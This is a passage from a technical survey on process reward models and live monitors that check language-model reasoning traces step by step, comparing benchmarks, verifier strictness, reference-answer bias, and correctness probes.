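ProcessBench draws its problems from four collections, ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions, and its solutions from 12 models. PRMBench has 6,216 test items designed to expose particular weaknesses in process reward models. Under its usual scoring, only the erroneous steps count as wrong, but the verifiers in *LeanPRM* mark everything after the first error as wrong. To avoid penalising them for this, *LeanPRM* reports how often a model correctly identifies the first error, so its PRMBench figures are not comparable with scores published elsewhere.

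Hard2Verify uses 200 solutions to difficult problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, in which human annotators marked the first errors. *LeanPRM* reports balanced accuracy on whole solutions, so a model gets credit for classifying a proof as flawed even if it marks the wrong step. It uses the same metric for IMO-GradingBench, which has about 33 human-graded proofs for each of 30 problems.

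The October 2026 comparison covers small verifiers and four commercial models. PRM800K-Verifier was trained on the human labels and LeanPRM-Verifier on labels made with Lean. Both used the same base model and the same number of training updates.

| Model | ProcessBench (F1) | PRMBench (first error found, %) | Hard2Verify (balanced accuracy, %) | IMO-GradingBench (balanced accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
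| Qwen3-4B, no verifier training | 74.3 | 42.5 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| PRM800K-Verifier-4B | 83.0 | 43.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| LeanPRM-Verifier-4B | 74.9 | 47.4 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 47.1 | 85.5 | 83.2 |

All of these models received the complete solution and wrote out their reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol ran inside a coding tool that adds its own instructions to the prompt, so small differences between it and the Claude models are hard to interpret.

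Claude Fable 5.1 scores 86.0 on Hard2Verify and 48.6 on PRMBench, but this doesn't mean competition proofs are easier to check. Random guessing would score 50 on Hard2Verify but very low on PRMBench, where the model has to pick out one step. Human experts and models often disagree about which step that is, as they did on the physics traces in the first section.

The scores in the PRMBench column are also surprisingly close. The four commercial models are within 1.5 points of one another, and the small LeanPRM-Verifier is level with them, although it trails them by 8 to 13 points on Hard2Verify. If ability were limiting the scores, the stronger models should score higher. The more likely limit is disagreement over where an error begins, but confirming that would require an audit of the disputed items.

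Some scores are inflated because the test solutions resemble the verifier's training data. PRM800K-Verifier comes close to the commercial models on ProcessBench, which has short solutions like those it was trained on, but it scores barely above chance on IMO proofs. Scores also depend on formatting, because the scoring program counts any answer it can't parse as wrong. This is probably why the untrained model scores below 50 on Hard2Verify.

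### Strictness

A verifier can go wrong by accepting too much or rejecting too much. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier's tendency in either direction its strictness. In one of the paper's examples, an 8-billion-parameter judge accepted a step that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the result is x + 59. The judge repeated the bad arithmetic in its critique without redoing the calculation. In another example, the judge rejected a correct area calculation over a quibble about how the solution read a diagram.

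Zhou and colleagues suspected that the judge leans towards a verdict before it writes the critique. To test this, they had a judge assess flawed solutions 16 times each and kept the solutions for which it sometimes accepted every step and sometimes found the exact error. They recorded its activations just before the paragraph on the wrong step and subtracted the average for the acceptances from the average for the correct rejections. Adding this difference to the judge's activations while it worked made it catch more errors but also reject more correct solutions. A similar adjustment in the lenient direction had the opposite effect.

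They then trained a probe to predict whether a solution was correct and used its output to decide which way to push. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge on ProcessBench, this method beat a vote over repeated judgements by 3.7 points and used a quarter of the computation. The probe assesses the whole solution, so a live monitor would need a version that works on unfinished solutions.

Judges with the same F1 can differ greatly in strictness. Suppose a judge finds 60% of first errors and accepts 90% of clean solutions. At a stricter setting, it finds 75% and accepts 70%. The F1 is 72 in both cases, but the stricter setting wrongly flags 30% of clean solutions instead of 10%.

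A verifier's strictness depends partly on its training labels. PRM800K-Verifier accepted about 79% of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench, although human graders passed only about 30%. LeanPRM-Verifier is too strict on ProcessBench, because its training labels count a true but unjustified step as an error and ProcessBench's labels often don't. As a longer training run progressed, the number of flags placed before the labelled first error rose from 158 to 236 and then 379. The researchers think this difference in labelling explains most of the verifier's 8-point deficit on ProcessBench, but they haven't tested it directly.

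### How far to trust a score

A verifier can give two steps the same score of 0.7 even if it has good grounds for one score and is nearly guessing at the other. Rollout labels make this worse because they come from small samples. If a step's true chance of success is 0.5, the share of successes in 16 rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.125, so a label of 0.375 or 0.625 would be unsurprising.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* has the verifier predict a range along with the score. It outputs a mean μ and a concentration κ, which together define a Beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve over the possible success chances. The standard deviation is

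σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

With μ = 0.7, a concentration of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.20, and a concentration of 50 gives 0.06. Ordinary training would treat 11 successes in 16 rollouts as an exact target of 0.6875. This method instead maximises the probability of 11 successes under the predicted curve, which penalises a wrong prediction less when it is uncertain than when it is confident.

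When the verifier chose among 16 answers, marking down those with many uncertain steps raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the base model. Its ability to tell right steps from wrong ones barely changed, with F1 scores moving by -0.6 to +1.2 points. This is expected because the method addresses sampling error but doesn't change what the label means. If a model reliably repairs a false step, the verifier should still learn to give that step a high score with high confidence.

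### When a better error-finder picks worse answers

The verifier that is best at locating errors is often not the best at choosing answers. Two papers tested the same five open verifiers on best-of-8 selection, but they used different models to write the candidate answers and partly different maths benchmarks.

| Verifier | ProcessBench (F1) | Accuracy of picks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers (%) | Accuracy of picks, Qwen2.5-14B answers (%) |
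|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 26.6 | 60.0 | 74.2 |
| RLHFlow-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 60.0 | 74.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 31.5 | 60.4 | 71.9 |
| Skywork-7B | 42.1 | 60.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 60.6 | 76.1 |

In the first set of answers, from *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, verifiers whose ProcessBench scores span 47 points differ by less than one point when picking one of eight answers. They had room to do better, since at least one of the eight was right for 69.1% of questions. In the second set, from *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, the verifier that is best at finding errors is also best at picking answers, but it beats simple majority voting by only 0.3 points, and the weaker verifiers rank in a different order than they do at finding errors.

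Differences between the tasks can explain much of this. To pick a good answer, a verifier only has to rank finished solutions to the same question, which it can do from their final lines without locating the error in a bad one. It also gets no credit for finding an error in a solution that ends with the correct answer.

The ranking of two verifiers on ProcessBench sometimes reverses on another task. PRM800K-Verifier beats LeanPRM-Verifier by 8 points on ProcessBench. But when each had to pick one of 16 IMO proofs, PRM800K-Verifier chose a correct one 33.2% of the time, close to the 32.4% expected from random picks, while LeanPRM-Verifier did so 35.9% of the time. Rahman and colleagues found a similar reversal in reinforcement learning. Of their two verifiers, the one with written explanations was weaker on ProcessBench, but the model trained on its rewards averaged 47.4% across six maths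 benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for the model trained with the other verifier. A team choosing a verifier therefore has to test it on the task it will be used for.

### From finished solutions to live traces

The benchmarks leave out much of what live monitoring involves. ProcessBench counts a flag one step after the first error as a miss, the same as no flag at all. But if the trace had 50 steps left, the late flag would still save nearly all of the wasted work. A flag one step early also counts as a miss, though a developer might welcome it if the trace was about to fail.

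The solutions are fixed, so nobody can tell whether the model would have later corrected a flagged error, as it does in Trace A. This matters more for current models, which often revise their work, than for the 2024 models that generated ProcessBench's solutions. Jia and colleagues limit their main analysis to reasoning without self-correction. The earlier tests by Yang and colleagues showed how often some verifiers reject solutions that contain a corrected error.

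The results for the commercial models in the table carry a further uncertainty because these models had read each solution to the end. An absurd final answer can help a judge find an error it would otherwise miss, but a plausible one might lead it to overlook an error, much as the reference answer seems to have misled Rahman and colleagues' labelling model. Finding out which effect is larger requires testing the judge on the same solutions with the later steps removed.

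## Monitors that see only the steps written so far

A live monitor has to judge each step before the later ones are written. To see how much harder this is, Yeadon and colleagues showed their 237 physics traces to monitors both in full and one step at a time. They also tested how much monitors improve when given the correct answer, which a live monitor normally doesn't have.

### Labelling the physics traces

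The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions that current models still often get wrong. The researchers kept text-only physics questions with an exact answer and several steps of reasoning, then dropped those that were inconsistent or had more than one defensible answer, which left 79. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question in numbered steps. The models made the mistakes in these solutions themselves, as nobody planted errors.

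Physicists labelled 174 of the traces. Claude Opus 4.8 separately labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 challenged those labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after also seeing labels GPT-5.5 had produced independently. The lead author then settled disagreements between the physicists and the models without knowing which side had proposed which label. The two sides agreed on whether a trace contained an error in 79.3% of cases. Their agreement on the exact step was 51.4%, which is low, though well above the 15.1% expected from random choice. In a pilot, pairs of human annotators agreed on the exact step only 43% of the time. Labels this uncertain prevent any monitor from scoring very high on locating errors.

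### One step at a time

Eight models served as monitors. In the stepwise test, a monitor received the question and the steps up to the current one, and judged whether the current step introduced the first error. A single "yes" flagged the whole trace. In the other tests, the monitor received the complete trace and gave one verdict. "Exact location" in the table is the share of the 107 flawed traces in which the monitor identified the right step.

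| What the monitor saw | Balanced accuracy | Exact location |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, later steps hidden | 0.614 | 0.196 |
| Whole trace, no reference answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Whole trace, plus the correct answer marked "unverified" | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Whole trace, plus the correct answer marked "known correct" | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Whole trace first, then the correct answer and a chance to revise | 0.783 | 0.418 |

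The figures here are averages over the eight monitors. Showing the monitors one step at a time instead of the whole trace lowered balanced accuracy by 0.023. That is small compared with the uncertainty in the whole-trace figure, whose 95% interval runs from 0.605 to 0.666. Exact location fell by a quarter. Supplying the correct answer raised balanced accuracy by 0.159, about seven times the drop from hiding the later steps.

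The choice of monitor mattered more than any of this. The next table gives the results for the whole trace without a reference answer.

| Monitor | Flawed traces flagged | Clean traces left alone | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 |
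| Grok 4.3 | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 |

In the stepwise test, specificity, the share of clean traces a monitor left alone, ranged from 0.178 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 0.967 for Claude Fable 5. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical study of step-by-step checking, distinguishes soundness mistakes, in which a verifier accepts a bad prefix, from completeness mistakes, in which it rejects a good one. DeepSeek V4 Flash made completeness mistakes on about 82% of clean traces, yet it located the first error in only 28% of flawed ones, so it was unusable for deciding which traces to stop.

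The more steps a clean trace has, the more likely a monitor is to raise a false alarm on it, as the earlier formula showed. If clean traces had about ten steps and each monitor's mistakes were independent, the two monitors' stepwise specificities of 0.967 and 0.178 would mean false alarms on about 0.3% and 16% of steps. But both monitors had higher specificity step by step than on whole traces, where they scored 0.961 and 0.078. The question in the stepwise prompt is narrower, which may have offset the extra chances for a false alarm.

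Yeadon and colleagues warn against treating the gap between the stepwise and whole-trace results as the effect of hiding later steps alone. The stepwise test also breaks the trace into pieces, requires many verdicts instead of one, and flags the whole trace if any step is flagged. The prompt tells the monitor to assume that someone has already checked the earlier steps. If a mistake in step 3 only becomes obvious at step 6, the monitor can't go back and name step 3. The researchers conclude that live monitoring can be substantially harder than judging finished traces, but they don't claim to have measured how much harder. A cleaner test would require a verdict on every step in both cases and vary only whether the monitor can see the later steps.

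*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that BiPRM, the verifier with a second, backward pass, was more accurate on late steps in its forward pass and on early steps in its backward pass. This is some evidence that later text helps most with judging early steps, where a live warning would save the most work.

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs alongside the reasoning model and can interrupt it. The monitor reads each new step together with the question and all the earlier steps. Its prompt contains descriptions of nine kinds of faulty reasoning and an instruction not to flag guesses or open questions. The best version located the first faulty step in 84.88% of traces, compared with 68.83% for an open process reward model.

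This figure is hard to compare with the 0.196 from the physics study. Wang and colleagues scored location only on flawed traces, so false alarms on clean traces didn't lower the score, and they leave studying those false alarms to future work. Four of their five sources of traces were attacks on the model, including one that traps it in a repeating loop, which is far easier to notice than a subtle slip in a physics derivation. The size of the test set is also unclear, since the paper describes 50 traces from each of five sources but reports a total of 450.

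### What happens when the reference answer is wrong

Giving the physics monitors the correct answer reduced their false alarms, raising the average share of clean traces they did not flag from 0.655 to 0.757. But it helped them detect errors only in traces with a wrong final answer, where the share of errors they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. In the 24 traces with a right answer but an error in the reasoning, that share fell by 8 points (95% interval −20 to +3). A program that only compared each trace's final answer with the correct one would have had a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on this dataset, higher than the monitors' average.

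Asking monitors for a verdict before showing them the correct answer made little difference. After seeing the answer, they flagged 94% of the wrong-answer traces they had previously passed, but only 18% of the right-answer traces with a hidden error.

To test the effect directly, Yeadon and colleagues kept the reasoning fixed and changed only the answer that the prompt presented as correct. They used seven of the eight monitors and 82 traces with wrong answers. When the prompt presented a trace's own wrong answer as correct, monitors flagged the trace 66 percentage points less often than when the prompt gave the true answer, and 39 points less often than when it gave no reference answer.

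Monitors also missed errors they had correctly located without a reference answer. In 177 cases, a monitor with no reference answer identified the exact step of the first error. The monitors judged 98 of those traces error-free when the prompt endorsed the wrong answer, but only 2 when it gave the true answer. Strong monitors were as vulnerable as weak ones. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer traces when it had no reference answer and 19% when the prompt endorsed the wrong one.

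The researchers then did the reverse with 50 clean traces, presenting as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The share of traces flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, the monitor marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong, although every step had been labeled sound.

A monitor can reasonably give weight to an answer it has been told is correct. But a test that supplies the answer measures the monitor's ability to compare answers as well as its ability to check reasoning. A live monitor usually has no answer to compare, so such tests overstate how well it would do. It is less clear how much monitors rely on the trace's own conclusion when they have no reference answer. The lower stepwise scores could result from losing that conclusion, but they could equally result from the other changes in the test.

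Reference answers can also be wrong even when no one has swapped them. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective. They corrected these answers before testing the monitors.

Most of the errors in the 24 right-answer traces were harmless. Eight occurred in an exploratory branch or were repaired later, seven concerned side claims that the question didn't ask about, and seven were slips that didn't change the answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two traces. In one of them, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is fitted to the bridge. The model argued that the amplitude goes down and answered "down", which happened to be right for the frequency. If a perfect error detector were used to stop every flawed trace, it would stop all 24, even though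 their answers were right.

### Errors that leave no mark in the text

An arithmetic check misses the error in Trace B from the first section, because only the plan is wrong. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) tested Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on 1,319 grade-school word problems to find out how common such failures are. The model solved 27.8% of the problems.

Hegde's detector uses a program to check every equation in the trace. It also checks whether the trace uses the numbers in the question, whether it computes the requested quantity, and whether each step uses only numbers from the question or an earlier step. A classifier combines these signals with the wording of the trace to estimate the chance that the answer is wrong. Its AUROC was 0.741.

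The detector could not do much better because 67.1% of the failed traces contained no false equation. In the training data, the two most common failures were a wrong plan with correct arithmetic (23.8%) and a misread question (23.7%). On the test questions, the detector flagged 12% of the wrong plans and 18.3% of the correct traces, so it was less likely to flag a wrong plan than a correct trace.

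In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, their owner eats three and bakes with four, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. The right answer is $18. Every equation is true, every number from the question appears, and the trace ends with an amount of money, as required. The detector put the chance of a wrong answer at 0.581, below its threshold of 0.683, so the trace passed.

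A person would reject the first line at once, because there is no reason to multiply the eggs laid by the eggs eaten. The error doesn't show in the trace alone, but it is obvious to anyone who compares the step with the question. A capable language model can make that comparison, so Hegde's figures show the limits only of monitors that check a trace against itself.

Other errors are harder to see from a prefix, however good the reader is:

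- If a model has forgotten a condition in the question, its unfinished trace can look the same as one in which the model plans to use the condition later. Two of Hegde's signals have this problem, since a prefix may not yet have used every number or computed what the question asks for.
- If a model recalls a false fact and then reasons consistently from it, only a monitor that knows the fact or can look it up will notice. The steps that follow give little help, because, as Zhu and colleagues found, they usually make sense given the mistake.
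- If the question is ambiguous or has an obvious but wrong reading, the monitor may misread it in the same way as the model.

There is some evidence that models share misreadings of programming tasks. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) studied coding agents that repeatedly produced a wrong fix without any sign of trouble. Each model's five wrong fixes for a task were nearly identical, so the agent was repeating one misreading. Of the tasks on which GPT-5 or Llama 4 failed this way, both failed on about half. Every model failed eight of the tasks on every run. A monitor built on a similar model could easily misread a task in the same way, although the study did not test monitors.

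Stronger models also misread questions, as do models working on harder problems. Annotators working with Wang and colleagues classified the errors in solutions to olympiad-level problems and found that about 35% were misreadings: misinterpretations (13.0%), missed conditions (10.8%) and mistakes in turning the wording into symbols (11.4%). Calculation errors made up 25.2%.

Hegde also tested the trace from outside. A program turns the trace's equations into a formula, changes one number in the question, and calculates the answer the trace's method would give. The model then answers the changed question, and a mismatch counts against the trace. In the example, if the eggs cost $5 each, the trace's method gives 205, but the model answered 450.

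This test rejected 81.4% of the traces with wrong plans or misread questions, but it also rejected 45.5% of the correct traces, largely because the model got most of the changed questions wrong. Passing was more informative than failing, since traces that passed were right 60.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% for all the traces tested. A trace that misreads the question will still pass if the model misreads the changed question in the same way. The test also needs a finished trace and a question with a suitable number to change, and 71% of the questions had one.

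Catching more errors might not have helped this model much. The detector triggered a second attempt on 540 questions, which fixed 58 wrong answers and made 50 right ones wrong. At those rates, retrying improves accuracy only if more than about 86% of the flagged answers are actually wrong, and 87.6% were. The failed traces also had few correct steps to keep, since at most 16% of them had any before their first false equation. A stronger model would probably fail in different ways and have a better chance of correcting its mistakes.

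### Keeping track of a long trace

Whether a step in a long trace is a mistake often depends on something written much earlier. A model may assume that Bob lives in the first house, work through the consequences, and contradict the assumption twenty steps later. The contradicting step can look reasonable when compared only with the steps around it.

Several systems therefore keep a record as the trace grows. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one that splits each paragraph into single statements and checks each against the question and a running list of statements that have already passed. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores both the latest step and the state of the whole prefix. The prefix score can fall as well as rise, so the monitor can recover from an early alarm if the model corrects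 itself, a mechanism the stepwise physics test lacked.

*VeryTrace* (2026) converts a trace into a structured form that a program can check, and uses a language model for the deductions the program can't handle. On ProcessBench, which consists of finished solutions, it found 90.3% of the errors, and 89.5% of the errors it reported were real. The number of checks grows with the number of steps.

ARBOR, the tree-building system from the first section, keeps the most detailed record of any of these monitors. A language model first labels each step with one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, verifying something or closing off a branch. An ordinary program then adds the step to a tree of everything established so far. Finally, a set of rules checks the step against the tree for 11 kinds of failure, including deriving something the established results don't permit,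 abandoning a branch that could still succeed, and repeating work.

Li and colleagues give an example from a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. At step 66 the model split the problem into two cases, and at step 90 it contradicted the assumption of the case it was working on. ARBOR flagged step 90. A process reward model missed the contradiction and instead flagged step 112, where the model correctly retracted it.

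The researchers ran ARBOR on traces from Qwen3-8B for logic puzzles, the 24 Game and planning tasks. Four experts then reviewed steps that ARBOR and simpler methods had flagged. Precision is the share of a method's reviewed flags that the experts confirmed, and recall is the share of all confirmed steps that the method flagged.

| Kind of failure | ARBOR precision | ARBOR recall | Best simpler method, precision | Best simpler method, recall |
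|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported deduction | 78% | 80% | 11% | 11% |
| Searching on after finding the answer | 77% | 87% | 11% | 13% |
| Abandoning a workable approach | 32% | 71% | 27% | 62% |
| Repetition | 64% | 37% | 62% | 45% |

ARBOR was far better at finding unsupported deductions, which were strongly associated with wrong answers. It had little or no advantage at finding abandoned approaches and repetition. The recall figures are probably too high, because the experts reviewed only steps that at least one method had flagged, so errors that every method missed weren't counted.

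The failures ARBOR finds also help separate traces with wrong answers from those with right ones. The number of failures of each kind per 100 steps gave an AUROC of 0.92 on the 24 Game, 0.87 on planning and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The five simpler signals together scored 0.79, 0.87 and 0.75. The failure counts cover the whole trace, so they don't show how early a warning would come.

A separate analysis by Li and colleagues comes closer to early warning. They matched steps at which a failure occurred with steps at which it could have occurred but didn't, then tried to tell the two apart using only the tree as it stood beforehand. On the 24 Game, the AUROC was 0.78 for deductions that the established results don't permit and 0.91 for abandoning a viable branch. With only the type of each recent step and its position, the AUROCs were 0.71 and 0.81. The results were weaker on the other two tasks.

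ARBOR is not ready to run as a live monitor. To decide whether a branch can still succeed, it uses the puzzle's known solution, exhaustive arithmetic or a planning program, and anyone with those tools could usually solve the problem directly. The labeling model handles steps in groups of fifteen, so its verdicts would lag behind the trace. One of the 11 failures, dropping a subgoal and never completing it, can only be confirmed at the end. Li and colleagues suggest using ARBOR's labels to train a lighter monitor that wouldn't need these tools, but they haven't tested one.

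Even ARBOR's exact checks miss some errors. In some traces with wrong answers, the path to the answer contained none of the 11 failures. About four-fifths of these traces misread a clue or the starting position, but misreadings were just as common in the other traces with wrong answers.

### One wrong flag can cause many

A drawback of keeping a record is that any mistake in it affects everything that depends on that mistake. This happened in ReasonDiag, a tool built to help people find errors in long traces (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026, *When the Chain Breaks*). ReasonDiag splits a trace into sentences, and GPT-5 identifies which earlier sentences each claim depends on. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence about the claim. GPT-5 also translates the claim and its premises into logical formulas so that the Z3 solver can check whether the claim follows. When an early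 claim fails, ReasonDiag marks the claims that depend on it as affected.

Annotators labelled 1,171 checkable sentences in 13 traces. ReasonDiag found 80.1% of the errors, but only 30.6% of its flags were right. GPT-5, given a simple prompt to judge whether each sentence was wrong, found 65.8% of the errors, and 43.2% of its flags were right. ReasonDiag's precision is low partly because Chen and colleagues wanted to miss as few errors as possible, so the tool flags a factual claim even when it finds no evidence or the sources conflict.

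Earlier flags led to 44.48% of ReasonDiag's false alarms. In one trace, the model stated that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. This is true. For example, 3 + 4 + 5 = 12, which is 15 − 3, and both 15 and 3 are triangular. But the fact-checker found a similar claim that wasn't equivalent and treated it as a refutation. That mistake led to 18 flagged steps in a row. The same trace had another run of 98 flagged steps, and only 8% of its flags were right.

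A person using ReasonDiag can handle such a run, because the tool shows which earlier claim the flags depend on and the person can check that claim first. An automatic monitor could be misled. To avoid false alarms, a developer might set it to stop a trace only after several flags, assuming that repeated flags confirm one another. Here, 18 flags would have stopped the trace because of one bad search result. Flags that depend on the same claim should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

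## Predicting the final answer's correctness from a prefix

Some monitors forecast whether the final answer will be right, without looking for errors, by learning which kinds of prefix tend to come before right answers. This takes little compute because it needs no second large model and no rollouts. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) lists published AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, some of them from the first four tokens of a trace. Much of that performance seems to come from telling hard questions from easy ones, and monitors do much worse when they have to compare two attempts at the same question.

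### What a monitor can read

Token entropy costs almost nothing to collect. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability pᵢ to every token it could write next, and the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If one token has probability 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy H is about 0.06. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, it is 0.69. A monitor usually averages H over the prefix. High entropy can mean that the model is uncertain how to proceed, or that there are two equally good ways to phrase the next sentence.

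A monitor can also ask the model how confident it is. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in two ways. They asked the model for a confidence score, and they asked it whether the answer would pass a checker, then compared the probabilities of "pass" and "not pass".

A monitor can predict correctness without relying on what the model reports about itself by forcing an early answer. It copies the prefix, adds a marker that closes the reasoning, and makes the model answer immediately. It can then check whether the answer is still changing from step to step, or how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one answer. A forced answer shows only what the model can work out from the text so far, and the model might do much better if it continued.

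Wording is the simplest signal. Song and colleagues search the prefix for phrases such as "wait" and "mistake" (correction), "maybe" (uncertainty), "double-check" (verification) and "final answer" (commitment). *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small classifier to sort steps into 13 types, such as restating the problem or verifying a result.

Probes on a model's activations can also predict outcomes other than correctness. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* used a probe to predict whether a model's final response would be safe, and the probe did better than monitors given only the text.

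### Training a probe at several points in a trace

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gives a simple recipe. David took 1,500 competition maths problems, half from the two easiest-rated groups (levels 1 and 2) and half from the two hardest (levels 4 and 5). Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1, each wrote one solution per problem, with a limit of 512 tokens. David then:

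1. cut every trace after 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 512 tokens;
2. pooled the final-layer activations of the last four tokens before each cut into one vector;
3. compressed that vector to at most 128 numbers, keeping the directions in which the examples differ most;
4. fitted a logistic regression on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest.

The logistic regression turns the compressed vector h into a probability:

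p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for traces that ended in a right answer and low for the others. Every prefix gets the label of its trace's final answer, so the ideal output is the probability that the final answer is right, given the probe's input.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained one small transformer instead of a separate probe for each point where the reasoning is cut off. The transformer takes the activations from all the steps so far and, after each step, updates its estimate of the chance that the final answer will be correct. They note that this estimate equals the true chance only if the activations retain everything in the prefix that is relevant to the outcome.

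All attempts at a question have to go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe can learn which questions the model gets right and recognise them in the test set. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that this mistake inflated results in an earlier paper and in earlier versions of the same one.

David's probe had an average AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens and stayed around 0.8 for roughly the first hundred. The best baseline, which combined entropy and length, reached 0.59 at eight tokens. David concludes that the model's internal assessment of its success emerges after a few tokens. But four tokens are barely enough for "Okay, so I need", and activations at that point still contain a lot of information about the question.

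### Sequential Bayesian Belief Tracking

A single score from the latest prefix doesn't reflect how the trace got there. Song and colleagues' method, Sequential Bayesian Belief Tracking, instead updates a belief as each new piece of evidence arrives. It assumes that the trace is always in one of two hidden states, high reliability (H) or low reliability (L).

The researchers estimate two likelihoods, ℓ(o | H) and ℓ(o | L), by measuring how often each observation o, such as a correction phrase, appears in traces that succeeded and in traces that failed. They count every prefix of a successful trace as H, even one that contains an error the model later fixed, so the states indicate whether the trace eventually succeeds, not whether its steps are valid.

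The tracker also has a probability of slipping from H to L, called p_error, and one of moving back, called p_recover. Before looking at the new observation, it adjusts the old belief π for these possible moves:

μₜ(H) = πₜ₋₁(H) × (1 − p_error) + πₜ₋₁(L) × p_recover

It then applies Bayes' rule, where μₜ(L) = 1 − μₜ(H):

πₜ(H) = ℓ(o | H) μₜ(H) / [ℓ(o | H) μₜ(H) + ℓ(o | L) μₜ(L)]

Suppose the belief in H is 0.6, p_error is 0.1 and p_recover is 0.05. The adjusted belief is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. The model now writes "wait, that's a mistake". If correction phrases turn up in 10% of prefixes from successful traces and 25% of those from failing ones, the new belief is

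(0.10 × 0.56) / (0.10 × 0.56 + 0.25 × 0.44) = 0.34

Later evidence can raise it again, unlike the first-error labels discussed earlier, which never switch back.

The formula treats observations as independent given the state, which describes prefixes poorly because each one contains all of the previous one. If the next prefix produces the same correction code, the belief in this example falls to 0.17, even if the model has made no second correction. Song and colleagues accept that the independence assumption is wrong and judge the formula by its results.

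The tracker was compared with moving averages, other summaries of the scores, and a classifier that uses score and length. A stricter audit added a classifier that uses the same scores, length and text codes as the tracker, but without the Bayesian updating. Positive AUROC figures and negative Brier figures in the table favour the tracker.

| Problems and model | Wrong answers | Numeric score only: Brier | Numeric score only: AUROC | Text markers: AUROC | Text markers after audit: AUROC |
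|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school), DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 28% | −0.010 | −0.007 | +0.056 | +0.031 |
| MATH-500 level 5, DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 71% | −0.156 | +0.017 | +0.110 | +0.069 |
| MATH-500 level 5, Qwen3-14B | 47% | −0.123 | −0.024 | −0.021 | −0.023 |
| RIMO-N (olympiad), DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 47% | −0.163 | −0.043 | +0.030 | +0.023 |
| RIMO-N (olympiad), Qwen3-14B | 44% | −0.133 | −0.065 | +0.045 | +0.021 |
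| AIME 2025, DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 52% | −0.182 | −0.107 | −0.004 | −0.029 |

On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the gain was 0.110 before the audit and 0.069 after it, and the audited gain was positive in 98% of the random splits. The gain disappears on AIME 2025. It also disappears on the same MATH-500 problems when a different model writes the traces, so the markers may reflect how one model writes more than anything general about failing traces. The small gains on RIMO-N are doubtful because the audit used the tracker's best-scoring version. A version fixed in advance ranked traces worse than the added classifier, by 0.102 for one model and 0.084 for the other.

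Song and colleagues also read the table's scores at the last prefix, once the trace is complete, so the table doesn't show how well the scores work as an early warning. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, a version that combines a numeric score with text codes had an AUROC of 0.500 after 5% of the trace, 0.586 (only a little better than guessing) after 25%, 0.733 after 75% and 0.786 at the end.

### Better probabilities, same ranking

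Tracking a numeric score gave better probabilities than a moving average did in all nine of the paper's settings, including three easier sets of MATH-500 problems that the table omits. In eight of the nine, however, it ranked traces less accurately than the best baseline did.

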